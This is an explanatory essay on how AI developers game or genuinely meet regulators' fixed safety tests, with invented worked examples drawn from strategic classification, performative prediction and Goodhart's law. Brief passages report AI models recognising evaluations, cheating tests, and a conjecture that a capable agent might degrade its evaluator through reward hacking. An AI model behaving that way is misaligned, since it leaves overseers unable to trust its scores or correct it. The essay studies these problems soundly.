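# How AI developers adapt to measurable compliance targets over repeated rounds

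## Regulators, developers and fixed metrics

When a regulator judges a product by a fixed measurement, its makers adapt to the measurement. Carmakers have tuned engines to emissions tests, schools have drilled pupils for exams, and AI developers train models with benchmarks in mind, which are standard sets of questions or tasks used to score them. Some of this adaptation is what the regulator hoped for, but some only raises the score. Two bodies of theory cover this process. *Strategic classification* deals with people or firms who alter their measured features to get a better decision, and *performative prediction* deals with predictive models whose use changes the data they are supposed to predict. Both bear on whether years of back-and-forth between a regulator and a group of AI developers over a test make the AI safer or only improve its scores.

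Take an invented case. A regulator publishes a safety test made up of a thousand requests for dangerous help, and scores each AI model by the percentage it turns down. No company may sell a model that scores below 60. One developer's model scores 50. The score is the *metric*, the measured quantity by which the regulator judges compliance, and 60 is the *pass mark*. The developer has several ways to find the missing ten points:

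- It can make the model safer. That may mean months of work on why the model gives in to dangerous requests, including kinds of request that nobody has yet written down.
- It can train the model on questions that resemble the published ones, which is quicker.
- It can submit a special version, more cautious than the one its customers will get.
- It can choose favourable test settings, such as extra safety instructions placed before every question, or the best of several runs.

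The regulator sees the same score of 60 whichever route the developer took. A change that raises the score is *improvement* if it does so by raising the quality the regulator cares about, and *gaming* if it leaves that quality no higher. Making the model safer is improvement, while the special version and the flattering settings are gaming. Training on similar questions could be either, depending on how much of what the model learns carries over to real users.

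Suppose the model used to refuse 50 per cent of dangerous requests both in the test and in ordinary use. After the extra training, it refuses 60 per cent in the test and 54 per cent in ordinary use. Four of the ten points gained in the test are improvement and six are gaming. The *test–field gap*, the difference between the test result and the result in ordinary use, has grown from zero to six points. Calculating this requires the field figure, and a regulator who could easily get a reliable one would hardly need the test.

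Gaming in this sense does not require bad faith. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* notes that OpenAI found several standard benchmarks accidentally mixed into GPT-4's training data. As such leaks spread, some gains on public leaderboards reflected real ability, but others reflected little more than familiarity with the questions. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) describes an older example, in which the official crash test used dummies the size of an average man, so airbags inflated at speeds meant for a body of that size and mass. The airbags passed, but the test did not measure how they affected smaller people.

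Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, use "gaming" more narrowly, only for methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. Their example is a school that admits pupils by the number of books in the family home, because that number correlates with success at school. Parents respond by filling an attic with books nobody reads. A wider meaning that includes fraud is more useful to a regulator, because fraud and loopholes can leave the same gap between score and safety. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, treat the two together for this reason. In their account, firms have an incentive either to get round a test or to meet its letter in ways that suit themselves better than society.

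### Why regulators use fixed metrics

A regulator could avoid the problem by not setting a number. It could require models to be "reasonably safe" and let officials or judges decide case by case afterwards. Lawyers call this kind of requirement a standard, and they call a requirement whose content is set in advance a rule. Kaplow (1992) compares the costs of the two in *Rules Versus Standards*. Rules usually cost more to write, but standards cost more to interpret and apply, and everyone who has to interpret a standard bears that cost again. People are also more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires before they act. These considerations favour a number when many firms must comply many times.

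Some AI rules already use training compute, the total number of operations that go into training an AI model, as a trigger for extra duties. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) favor this metric because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider, such as the company that rents out the chips, can verify it. One Nvidia A100 chip at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, and multiplying that by the number of chips and weeks gives a rough total. But they call compute an imperfect proxy for risk, since some models trained with a lot of it may pose little danger and some trained with less may pose a lot. They would therefore use it as a first filter and decide which safeguards a model needs after closer examination. They also list metrics that track risk better, including direct tests of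 what a model can do, but note that these are much harder to measure. Regulators face this tradeoff repeatedly, because the metric that is easiest to check is seldom the one that best tracks harm.

A common test also applies equally to every company. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe that evaluations make different AI systems comparable on a particular dimension. They are wary of such comparisons because AI companies also help design and promote the evaluations, so a test that looks neutral may reflect the interests of the firms it is later used to judge.

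The U.S. Code's *§ 30111. Standards* requires every motor vehicle safety standard to be "stated in objective terms". Carmakers relied on an earlier version of this provision when they challenged a federal rule on crash protection. Compliance depended on readings from a test dummy, but the specification was so loose that the dummy's neck could be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces measured on its head. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit majority struck down the dummy requirement, holding that an objective test must give identical results under identical conditions and must rest on instrument readings rather than opinion. The agency had promised not to hold a failed test against a manufacturer if differences between dummies explained the failure. The court called that promise "illusory" because officials would have to judge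 when it applied.

The carmakers had also argued that the dummy was a poor predictor of what a crash does to a human being, but the court saw no need to decide that point because the test's lack of repeatability was enough to reject it. One judge, dissenting in part, thought the majority's definition of "objective" was too broad and feared that the ruling would indefinitely delay a device likely to save lives. This is one decision under one statute, which separately requires standards to meet the need for safety.

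A regulator who follows this advice ends up with a public, stable and repeatable test, and those properties make it easy to train for. Coglianese and Nash reach a similar conclusion about performance-based regulation in general, in which the regulator specifies a result and the firm chooses the method. This freedom is meant to save money and encourage invention, but it also leaves all four routes to 60 open, so the rule can be no better than its test.

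### Rounds and roles

A *round* is one cycle in which the regulator sets or keeps a test, developers respond, and results come in. In the invented case, the developer ends the first round with a score of 60. If the regulator then learns that approved models still give dangerous help in ordinary use, it may write new questions or raise the pass mark to 70. Developers then start the second round knowing something about how this regulator writes questions. The airbag case went through at least two rounds, because regulators later added dummies of other sizes.

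*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that AI regulation tends to treat developers as passive recipients of rules, when in practice they reorganise around them. As a result, Paz argues, compliance can rise while the harm moves somewhere less visible. Paz offers no data for this, but the two theories address the gap in regulation that Paz describes, because they account for how developers respond to rules.

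Neither theory was developed for AI regulation, so the vocabulary needs translating. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the newer field, and Hardt and colleagues supply the terms for the older one.

| AI regulation | Strategic classification | Performative prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | "Jury", who publishes a classifier | Decision-maker, who puts a model into use |
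| Test and pass mark | Classifier | Predictive model |
| Developer | "Contestant", or agent | Member of the population that reacts |
| Measured behaviour of the AI system | Features, which the agent can change at a cost | Data, which shift with the model in use |
| Real-world safety | True label | Outcome |

In performative prediction, the "model" corresponds to the regulator's test, and "retraining the model" corresponds to revising the test. This can confuse readers who come from AI, because the AI system is among the things that react to the test.

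The game that Hardt and colleagues set up does not fully match AI regulation. Its Jury tries to classify each Contestant by the features it had *before* it reacted to the classifier, so making a model safer in order to pass would count as a distortion, just as memorising the test questions would. The original theory therefore does not account for genuine improvement, which later work has had to add. For example, *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025), which concerns organisations that train a model together, introduces measures to separate behaviour that raises welfare from gaming.

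Performative prediction also fits AI regulation loosely because a regulator observes less than the basic version assumes. In that version, the decision-maker collects fresh data after each deployment, including outcomes, and fits the next model to that data. A safety regulator sees test scores immediately but learns about real-world safety only through incidents and complaints, which arrive late and cover a minority of cases. Results about repeated revision therefore apply to AI regulation only to the extent that the regulator can observe what happens after deployment.

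### Goodhart's law and what it leaves out

Goodhart's law, the best-known remark about targets, comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply, because past data showed a stable relationship between the quantity of money and total income, and hence inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure with the most stable record. By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart acknowledges that the oil shock and the property bust of 1973–74 would have weakened them anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that countries had chosen as targets.

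Luck could explain part of that, because the steadiest of several series is likely to look more ordinary later. But luck alone would only make the chosen series similar to the others, and Goodhart saw it do worse than them.

At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart stated as a law that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart described this as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the version most people quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version leaves out Goodhart's point that authorities like to show they have met the targets they set, and may hold back when they notice a firm manipulating the result. A regulator whose reputation depends on rising scores has similar reasons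 not to examine them closely.

AI benchmarks fit the pattern. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) warns that a score can misrepresent the underlying ability when developers train on a benchmark's items, report results selectively, or tune to the tastes of human raters. The warning is sound, but a regulator choosing a pass mark also needs to know how large the distortion will be, whether it will grow, and whether revising the metric will help.

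In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study a statistician who publishes a scoring formula and people who then inflate their measured features at a known cost. When that cost rises with the square of the inflation, each feature pushes the score up by w²/c, where w is the feature's weight in the formula and c reflects how costly it is to fake. Doubling the weight quadruples the distortion, and doubling c halves it. The statistician can calculate the total distortion and subtract it, much as a regulator who knew that every developer gained six points by gaming could move the pass mark from 60 to 66. People still bear the cost of manipulation even though the statistician corrects for it. The correction also depends on knowing the cost and on its being the same for everyone. No single pass mark would be right for both a developer that games by ten points and one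 that refuses to game at all.

Growth depends on how hard developers optimise and on the evaluation they face. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, point out that the term "Goodhart's law" covers several distinct failures, and that a metric can be useful for improving a system until people optimise it so far that more effort does no good or does harm. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) considers an AI agent facing an evaluator. A broader evaluation helps as long as the agent only shifts effort from what the evaluator ignores to what it checks. The paper conjectures that a capable enough agent might instead produce work that is harder to assess, degrading the evaluation faster than its owner can improve it.

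An argument from 1954 offers some hope for revision. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount how Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, asked whether a public forecast can come true even though people react to it. For example, a forecast that a road will be 80 per cent full might deter drivers, leaving it 50 per cent full, while a forecast of 40 per cent might attract them, making it 70 per cent full. If the response is a straight line between those points, a forecast of 60 per cent will come true. The general proof requires only that the outcome stay within fixed limits and respond to the forecast without sudden jumps. A published number can therefore be accurate even after people react to it. However, the proof does not show how a regulator could find that number, or whether repeated revision will reach it. Making a forecast come true is also easier than writing a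 rule that makes anybody safer.

### Kinds of evidence

There is less direct evidence on performance-based regulation than its popularity would suggest. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* found the case for it "largely theoretical and conjectural", with little empirical research on its strengths and weaknesses. An argument about how AI developers respond to repeated tests has to draw on several kinds of evidence.

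Proofs show what follows from assumptions about costs, information and who moves first, but not whether a given AI company meets those assumptions. Simulations can relax some of the assumptions, but the simulated firms can game a metric only in ways the programmer allows. When Hardt and colleagues tried their method on real spam data from a Brazilian social network, for example, they had to model how hard it would be for spammers to change their messages. Field experiments avoid that guesswork by observing real people with real stakes, but they are usually short and involve people with far fewer resources than an AI developer.

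Vehicle testing and credit scoring provide records of large firms dealing with the same authorities over decades, which experiments lack. For cars, road measurements can also be compared with laboratory measurements, showing the gap between test and field results. These records cannot establish how closely an engine or a loan applicant resembles an AI model, which a developer can retrain in weeks and which may itself recognize signs of a test.

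Published AI releases involve the relevant companies and products, but the pressure on those companies comes mostly from customers and rivals rather than regulators. A firm trying to top a leaderboard may behave differently from one that needs a score of 60 to stay on the market. Laboratory tests can show that an AI model is able to cheat or recognise an evaluation, but not how often it does so in use. The AI rules that contain a number are the closest match to a regulator enforcing a pass mark, although they are new and few have been through a second round.

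## Theory of one round: how a firm responds to a published test

In the game that Hardt and colleagues set out, the Jury, or regulator, first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting the Contestant, or developer. The Contestant then reads the rule and decides whether to change its features before the Jury sees them.

Acceptance is worth +1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2. Changing features from x to y costs c(x, y), and leaving them unchanged costs nothing. The Contestant's *best response*, the action that serves it best given what the Jury has done, is the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y), where f(y) is the verdict on y. A Contestant who would pass anyway therefore changes nothing, while one who would fail makes the lowest-cost change that passes, but only if it costs less than 2.

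The Jury is judging Contestants as they were before they responded to its rule, so it needs a rule that is accurate after they respond. That rule may differ from the one that best fits the data the Jury has already collected.

### Why the obvious pass mark fails

Suppose a regulator wants to approve models with a real safety level of 60 or more, and a model's score equals its real safety level unless the developer games the test. Each point of gaming costs 0.2 and approval is worth 2, so a developer will pay for any increase of less than ten points. If the regulator sets the pass mark at 60, every model with a real safety level above 50 gets through. That mark may have separated safe from unsafe models perfectly in past data, because developers had no reason to game the test when the regulator collected the data.

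A pass mark of 70 corrects the error. The developer of a model at 61 raises the score by nine points and passes, while the developer of a model at 59 would need eleven points and gives up. The regulator now approves the models it meant to approve, even though many of their scores are inflated.

Hardt and colleagues prove a general version of this for what they call separable costs, where each state has a value and the cost of moving between two states is the difference between their values. Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs the price of 50 books. The best rule is then a cutoff on this value, and the Jury can find a nearly optimal cutoff from labelled examples. In their experiment on 7,076 posts, this method beat a standard classifier at detecting spam even when spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

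When costs are less orderly, even approximating the best rule closely is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is also hard to find a locally optimal rule, one that no small change would improve. These are worst-case results, and a regulator choosing one number on one scale has a much easier problem.

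The stricter mark burdens honest firms. At 60, a model with real safety of 64 passes without gaming. At 70, its developer must game the test for six more points to get an approval the model already deserved. This costs 1.2, more than half the value of turning a rejection into an approval. A developer that refuses to game fails. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the "social burden" as the average cost that qualified people must bear to be accepted. They prove, for a broad class of costs, that any rule more accurate than the naive one also raises this burden. The regulator can trade accuracy against burden by choosing a mark between the naive one and the most accurate one, but any higher mark reduces accuracy and adds to the burden.

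The burden is also uneven. If one group pays κ times as much as another for the same change, and the two are otherwise alike, Milli and colleagues show that the difference in burden is κ − 1 times the burden of the group that pays less. A small laboratory that pays twice as much per point as a large one would carry twice the burden, and the difference would grow as the mark rose.

### A worked example with improvement

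So far, nothing the firm does makes its model safer. The following example, which uses invented numbers, lets the firm improve safety too. Its model scores 52, which matches the model's real safety, and the pass mark is 60. The firm can gain *a* points by making the model safer, at a cost of a²/2 million dollars, and *g* points by gaming the test, at a cost of g²/6 million dollars. With either method, each additional point costs more than the last, as it would if the firm made the easiest changes first.

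The firm needs a + g = 8 at the lowest cost. At the margin, another point of improvement costs a, and another point of gaming costs g/3. If these costs differed, the firm could save money by doing less of the more expensive activity and more of the cheaper one. Its spending is therefore lowest when a = g/3, or g = 3a. Since a + g = 8, this gives a = 2 and g = 6.

The firm raises its score by eight points for 8 million, spending 2 million on improvement and 6 million on gaming. The same rise would have cost 10.7 million through gaming alone and 32 million through improvement alone. Real safety rises by two points, from 52 to 54, so a quarter of the gain in the score is real.

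The same reasoning works for any gap of *d* points. The firm closes *d*/4 points by improving and 3*d*/4 by gaming, and spends *d*²/8 million dollars. If approval is worth 12.5 million dollars, passing is profitable when *d*²/8 is less than 12.5, or when the gap is less than ten points.

| Real safety at start | Gap to 60 | Cost of passing (million dollars) | Response | Final score | Real safety at end |
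|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 12 | 18 | Does not try | 48 | 48 |
| 52 | 8 | 8 | Improves by 2, games by 6 | 60 | 54 |
| 56 | 4 | 2 | Improves by 1, games by 3 | 60 | 57 |
| 64 | 0 | 0 | Does nothing | 64 | 64 |

Every firm that starts between 50 and 60 finishes on exactly 60, leaving no scores just below it. Economists call this *bunching*, an unusual concentration of results just on the favourable side of a threshold. It happens because the reward is all-or-nothing, so a sixty-first point costs money but brings no further reward. Milli and colleagues use this argument in their proofs, and *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) makes it for rules that add up several weighted features. Real test scores vary from run to run, so a careful firm would aim a little above 60 and the cluster would be less sharp.

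Bunching shows that firms responded to the mark, but not how. If gaming were impossible in this example, firms starting above 55 would still find it worthwhile to reach 60 through improvement alone and would stop there, so scores would still bunch at 60.

A reward that rises with the score produces no bunching. If each extra point brought in 1 million dollars, as a high place on a leaderboard might, every firm in the example would improve by one point and game by three, including the one that started at 64. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that researchers have used both kinds of reward.

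### Whether a stricter mark brings more improvement

Raising the mark from 60 to 64 has opposite effects on two of these firms. The firm at 56 now needs eight more points, so it improves by two instead of one. The firm at 52 would have to spend 18 million, so it gives up and doesn't make the two points of improvement it would have made with the mark at 60. Its model also stays off the market, which may be what the regulator wants. The overall effect depends on how many firms are near the mark and how many are far below it.

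The split stays at 1:3 whatever the mark, but only because the two cost curves have the same shape. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, assume instead that a person chooses either gaming or improvement, each with a fixed cost and an uncertain gain. Improvement costs more but tends to raise the score more. Gaming may be enough for people close to the mark, while people further away need improvement to have a good chance of passing, and those furthest away do nothing. A stricter mark can then move unqualified people from gaming to improvement, because gaming no longer raises their scores enough.

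*PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite extreme from the original game and assumes that every change is real. If the true requirement is 60 and everyone can improve by up to five points, any pass mark from 60 to 65 gives no errors, because everyone who passes is qualified and everyone who was already qualified can pass with some effort. A regulator deciding whether to raise a mark therefore needs to know whether developers would gain the next few points through real improvement or through gaming. A higher mark improves safety if developers have used up the easy ways to game the test, but otherwise it mostly leads to more gaming.

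### When a rule can draw out improvement

In the worked example the firm always improves a little, because the first points of improvement take almost no effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, study a case in which an agent may not improve at all. The agent has a fixed budget of effort, which it can shift between activities at constant rates. If an hour of gaming adds three points to the only score that counts and an hour of improvement adds two, the agent spends every hour gaming, and no reward based on that score alone will change this.

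Adding a second score can make studying more worthwhile than cheating. In their classroom example, a student can cheat on a test, copy homework answers or study. Suppose an hour of cheating adds three points to the test score, an hour of copying adds three to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds two to each. If the two scores count equally, studying earns four points an hour, while cheating or copying earns three. If these returns stay constant, the student keeps studying as long as neither score counts for more than twice as much as the other.

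The general condition compares an hour of honest work with the quickest combination of gaming that would match it on every score. Here that combination is 40 minutes of cheating plus 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total, so studying is quicker. If cheating and copying each yielded five points an hour, the combination would take only 48 minutes, and the student would never study under any grading scheme that rewards higher scores. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when the combination takes at least as long as the honest work, some weighted sum of the scores will induce the honest work. They also prove that if no weighted sum works, no more elaborate rule that rewards higher scores will work either.

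For AI, the result supports using several tests with different shortcuts. A regulator might combine its published questions with a session in which outside experts try to break the model. Training on lookalike questions raises the score on the published questions but may do little in the expert session, while making the model safer improves both results. Adding a test with the same shortcut doesn't help, because the same hour of gaming raises both scores.

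*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) points out that this result assumes agents always want a higher score, have linear costs, and know exactly how their effort turns into scores and how the evaluator will use those scores. The first assumption doesn't fit a firm facing a pass mark, which stops trying to raise its score once it has passed.

### Work that no test measures

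A firm can also do harm by neglecting whatever the regulator does not measure, even if it does not game the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Their opening example is a plan to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and spoken and written expression in favour of the basic skills in the exam.

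When a worker's tasks compete for the same attention, stronger rewards for one task draw effort away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder the competing tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be. In some cases a fixed wage is best, even when the employer can measure part of the work well.

An AI developer's safety staff might divide their time between making a model refuse dangerous requests, which the regulator tests, and checking whether it misleads users, which the regulator does not test. If the passing mark for refusals is high, the developer could move most of the staff to that work. The model would actually get better at refusing, but it could still become less safe overall. Lowering the mark would help only if the developer had some other reason to do the untested work, such as customer pressure.

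Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two alternatives to weak rewards. An employer can give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, so that a strong reward for one group does not distract the other. It can also restrict activities that compete with the work it wants.

### Remedies and what they cost

The second alternative suggests making gaming harder. For instance, a regulator could check that the submitted model is the one customers will get. Suppose such checks triple the cost of gaming in the worked example, from g²/6 to g²/2. Improvement and gaming now cost the same, so firms split their effort evenly. A firm six points short improves by three points instead of one and a half, but its total cost doubles from $4.5 million to $9 million. A firm eight points short would have to spend $16 million, so it gives up. The regulator also has to pay for the checks. Keeping the questions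 secret is another way to raise the cost of gaming, although Hardt and colleagues and Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that outsiders can work out a hidden rule from the decisions it produces.

The regulator can also rely less on measurements that are easy to game. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models a decision-maker who puts a weight β on a measured feature. Each agent inflates the feature in proportion to β and to its own skill at gaming. That skill varies and nobody else can see it, so a high reading might reflect high quality or skilled gaming. Raising β increases gaming and makes the reading less informative.

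They illustrate the result with three weights. Before anyone games, the best weight is 1. A decision-maker who used a weight of 0.7 and then analysed the resulting data would arrive at 0.7 again. Yet a lower weight, say 0.6, gives more accurate decisions. Moving slightly below 0.7 loses almost no accuracy, because 0.7 is the best fit to the data at that point, and it reduces gaming, which improves the data.

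A weight of 0.6 is hard to stick to. Once agents game less, the new data suggest a weight of about 0.75, so the decision-maker seems to be ignoring good evidence. A regulator in this position would face pressure to raise the weight, which would undo the benefit.

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball 2019) extends the analysis to scores built from several features, such as credit scores. To discourage gaming, the best score gives some features less weight than their information seems to justify, and it gives others more to keep the total right on average. It reduces weight most on the features where people differ most in their ability to game. If everyone could game equally well, the decision-maker could subtract the inflation, as Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician does. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) likewise finds that a feature should lose weight as it becomes easier to manipulate.

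Ball also offers a partial solution to the commitment problem. An intermediary sees the separate features and passes on only the combined score, so the decision-maker cannot reweight them. A testing institute could do the same for an AI regulator, but the regulator would then learn less about each model.

Neither model allows for improvement, which matters for AI because reducing the weight on a test makes the score more trustworthy but also gives the developer less reason to make the model safer. In the leaderboard version of the worked example, halving the reward to half a million dollars a point cuts gaming from three points to one and a half, but also cuts improvement from one point to half a point. Where a regulator has only one test, reducing its weight would mean attaching smaller consequences to the result, such as extra conditions on a sale instead of a ban.

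The remaining remedy is to measure the causes of quality. Podimata describes work that separates causal features, which affect a person's real qualification, from proxies, which are only correlated with it. Studying causes knowledge, for example, while owning books is mostly a proxy for it. When a rule rewards causal features, people respond to it by improving their real qualifications.

Dropping all the proxies can make a classifier less accurate, however. *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation* (2020) compares several approaches on an artificial data set. An ordinary classifier had an error rate of 10.3 per cent before people adapted and 35.8 per cent afterwards. Dropping the features that people could fake raised the error rate before adaptation to 28.0 per cent and barely changed the rate afterwards, at 35.2 per cent. A classifier that kept those features but was built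 to encourage changes in the causal ones had error rates of 10.2 per cent before adaptation and 20.6 per cent afterwards.

Those last results come from a setting where the designer knew exactly which features caused what, which an AI regulator does not know. A regulator might suspect that careful filtering of training data makes models safer and start to measure filtering, but then find that developers filter in ways that satisfy the inspector and change little else.

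### What one round leaves out

The standard model assumes that developers understand the rule at once and respond perfectly, and that the regulator knows how burdensome each response is for them. In practice, people learn how to respond over time. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who traded advice in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. The first results under a new test may therefore show less gaming than later ones, and a pass mark that looks well chosen after a year may look worse later.

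In a single round, a point of gaming is as useful to the firm as a point of improvement, but it is less useful if the test will change. The firm that began at 52 ends with real safety of 54 and a score of 60. If the regulator replaces all the questions and the six gamed points disappear, the firm starts again from 54. Had it earned all eight points by improvement, it would start from 60 and need no more. A firm that expects new questions therefore has a reason to earn a larger share of its points by improvement than the 1:3 split implies.

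However, a firm may hold back if it thinks a good result will lead the regulator to raise the target. Gaming may also get easier with practice, since a developer that has built a system for generating lookalike questions can reuse it on the next test.

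## Theory of repeated revision: when changing the test settles down

When a regulator revises a test that developers have learned to game, the developers adapt again, and the regulator may have to revise it once more. In *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked when this process settles down. The decision-maker in their model refits its rule to the latest data after each round, without trying to predict how anyone will react.

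### A rule that changes its own data

The symbol θ stands for the numbers that define the rule, which for a regulator could be a single pass mark or the weights in a scoring formula. Once rule θ is in force, people respond to it, and the decision-maker sees data drawn from a distribution D(θ). For example, D(60) is the distribution of scores and safety records that follows from a pass mark of 60. Perdomo and colleagues call D the distribution map. In the basic model, D depends only on the current rule, so a pass mark of 60 produces the same distribution whether it is the first mark or the twentieth.

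A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly rule θ does on a case z. The *performative risk* of a rule is its average loss on the data that it produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

The rule appears twice in this formula because it is used to judge the cases and also influences them. The *performative optimum* is the rule with the lowest performative risk. A *stable point* is a rule that does at least as well as any other rule on the data it produces, so its maker sees no reason to revise it. That comparison holds the data fixed, although a different rule would have produced different data.

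Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable forecast may not have the lowest error. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and that chance rises by a fifth of a percentage point for every point a published forecast is above 50 per cent. A forecast of 75 per cent is stable because it raises the chance to exactly 75 per cent. But a forecast of 83 per cent has a lower average squared error, 0.183 against 0.188, even though it raises the chance to only about 77 per cent. The exaggerated forecast makes the event more likely, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

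Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of reducing loss "learning" and "steering". Regulators want to steer, since the purpose of a safety test is to make models safer. However, the loss in this theory usually measures prediction errors, and a regulator can predict well without making anything safer. For example, a test that correctly identified every model on the market as dangerous would have no prediction error.

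### Why small reactions settle down

Perdomo and colleagues call the cycle of refitting *repeated risk minimisation*. If θₜ is the rule in round t, the next rule θₜ₊₁ is the one with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ). Whether the cycle settles depends on three quantities:

- ε is the *sensitivity*, or how far the data shift when the rule changes by one unit. The measure of the shift is the smallest average distance that cases would have to move to turn one set of data into the other.
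- β is how strongly a shift in the data pulls on the rule. If a case moves by one unit, the slope of the loss changes by at most β.
- γ is how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best rule. When γ is large, the best rule sits at the bottom of a steep bowl and a small disturbance hardly moves it.

If ε is less than γ/β, repeated revision leads to a single stable point from any starting rule. The proof follows two rules that are one unit apart:

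1. By the definition of ε, the data that the two rules produce differ by at most ε.
2. That difference changes the slope of the average loss by at most εβ.
3. The best-fitting rule is where the slope is zero. The slope changes by at least γ for each unit that the rule moves, so the best-fitting rules for the two sets of data are at most εβ/γ apart.

When εβ/γ is below 1, every round therefore brings any two rules closer together. Such a process has exactly one resting point and always approaches it (Banach's fixed-point theorem). Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that no better general guarantee is possible for a decision-maker who refits only to the latest data. It also finds that, under related assumptions, averaging the last two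 rounds of data raises the limit on the equivalent ratio from 1 to about 1.155.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that convergence can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. For example, if the loss has no curvature, even a tiny reaction can make the rule swing back and forth between the two ends of its range.

Sudden jumps in behaviour cause the same problem. Suppose people are careful when the forecast probability of an accident is above one half, so no accident happens (an outcome of 0), and careless when it is below one half, so one does (an outcome of 1). A forecaster who starts at 1 and then always forecasts the last outcome will alternate between 1 and 0 forever. There is no stable point. The performative optimum is a forecast of one half, which is always wrong by a half, because every other forecast is wrong by more.

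### The simulated lender

Perdomo and colleagues tested repeated revision on a simulated lender. They used records of 18,357 people from a credit-scoring competition on Kaggle, choosing a sample in which 45 per cent had defaulted on a loan. The lender predicted default from ten features, three of which borrowers could alter: the share of their available credit they were using, and their numbers of open credit lines and property loans.

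Each borrower wanted a lower predicted risk, but changing their features from x to x′ carried a penalty of ‖x′ − x‖²/2ε, which grew with the square of the distance. A borrower's best response was therefore to shift each alterable feature by ε times its weight in the lender's formula, in whichever direction lowered the predicted risk. A larger ε meant a smaller penalty and bigger shifts. These shifts were all gaming, because nobody's real chance of default changed.

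The lender's formula settled within a few rounds when ε was small but never settled when ε was large. In a simpler version with two features, the formula settled close to the performative optimum when ε was small and swung back and forth when ε was large.

The theorem's condition was much stricter than the simulation required. Of the values tested, only ε = 0.01 met it, but the formula also settled at higher values. A regulator that cannot meet the condition may therefore still see its revisions settle. However, the simulated borrowers responded smoothly, immediately and exactly as programmed, which made convergence easier.

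### A pass mark that chases inflation

This example uses invented numbers to apply the same process to the firm that splits its effort 1:3 between improvement and gaming. In every round the firm builds a new model whose real safety starts at 50, and the regulator wants it to reach 60. Approval is valuable enough that the firm always does what it takes to pass. After each round the regulator measures the inflation, which is the score minus real safety, and sets the next pass mark at 60 plus that inflation.

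| Round | Pass mark | Real safety | Inflation | Firm's cost (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 52.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 67.5 | 54.4 | 13.1 | 38.3 |
| 3 | 73.1 | 55.8 | 17.3 | 66.8 |
| 4 | 77.3 | 56.8 | 20.5 | 93.5 |
| 10 | 87.7 | 59.4 | 28.3 | 178 |
| Limit | 90 | 60 | 30 | 200 |

Three-quarters of every extra point on the mark comes from gaming, so the next mark is 60 + 0.75 × (current mark − 50). This formula leaves only a mark of 90 unchanged. The mark's distance from 90 shrinks by a quarter each round and is less than one point after twelve revisions. In the theorem's terms, β/γ is 1 and ε is 0.75, which is below the limit.

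The regulator eventually gets its 60 points of real safety, but at a high price. With the mark at 90, the firm spends 50 million dollars on ten points of improvement and 150 million on thirty points of gaming for every new model. If gaming were impossible, a mark of 60 would produce the same safety for 50 million. Getting there also takes twelve revisions, which is a long time if each one takes a year.

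The marks never settle if each extra point on the mark leads to more than one point of inflation. At 1.2 points, the marks run 60, 72, 86.4 and 103.7, the last of which is impossible on a test scored out of 100. Since the firm's score always equals the mark, inflation can grow faster than the mark only if real safety falls, in this case from 50 to 48, 45.6 and 42.7. This could happen if the firm moved its safety staff onto test preparation. Raising the mark would then make the problem worse, and the regulator would respond by raising it again.

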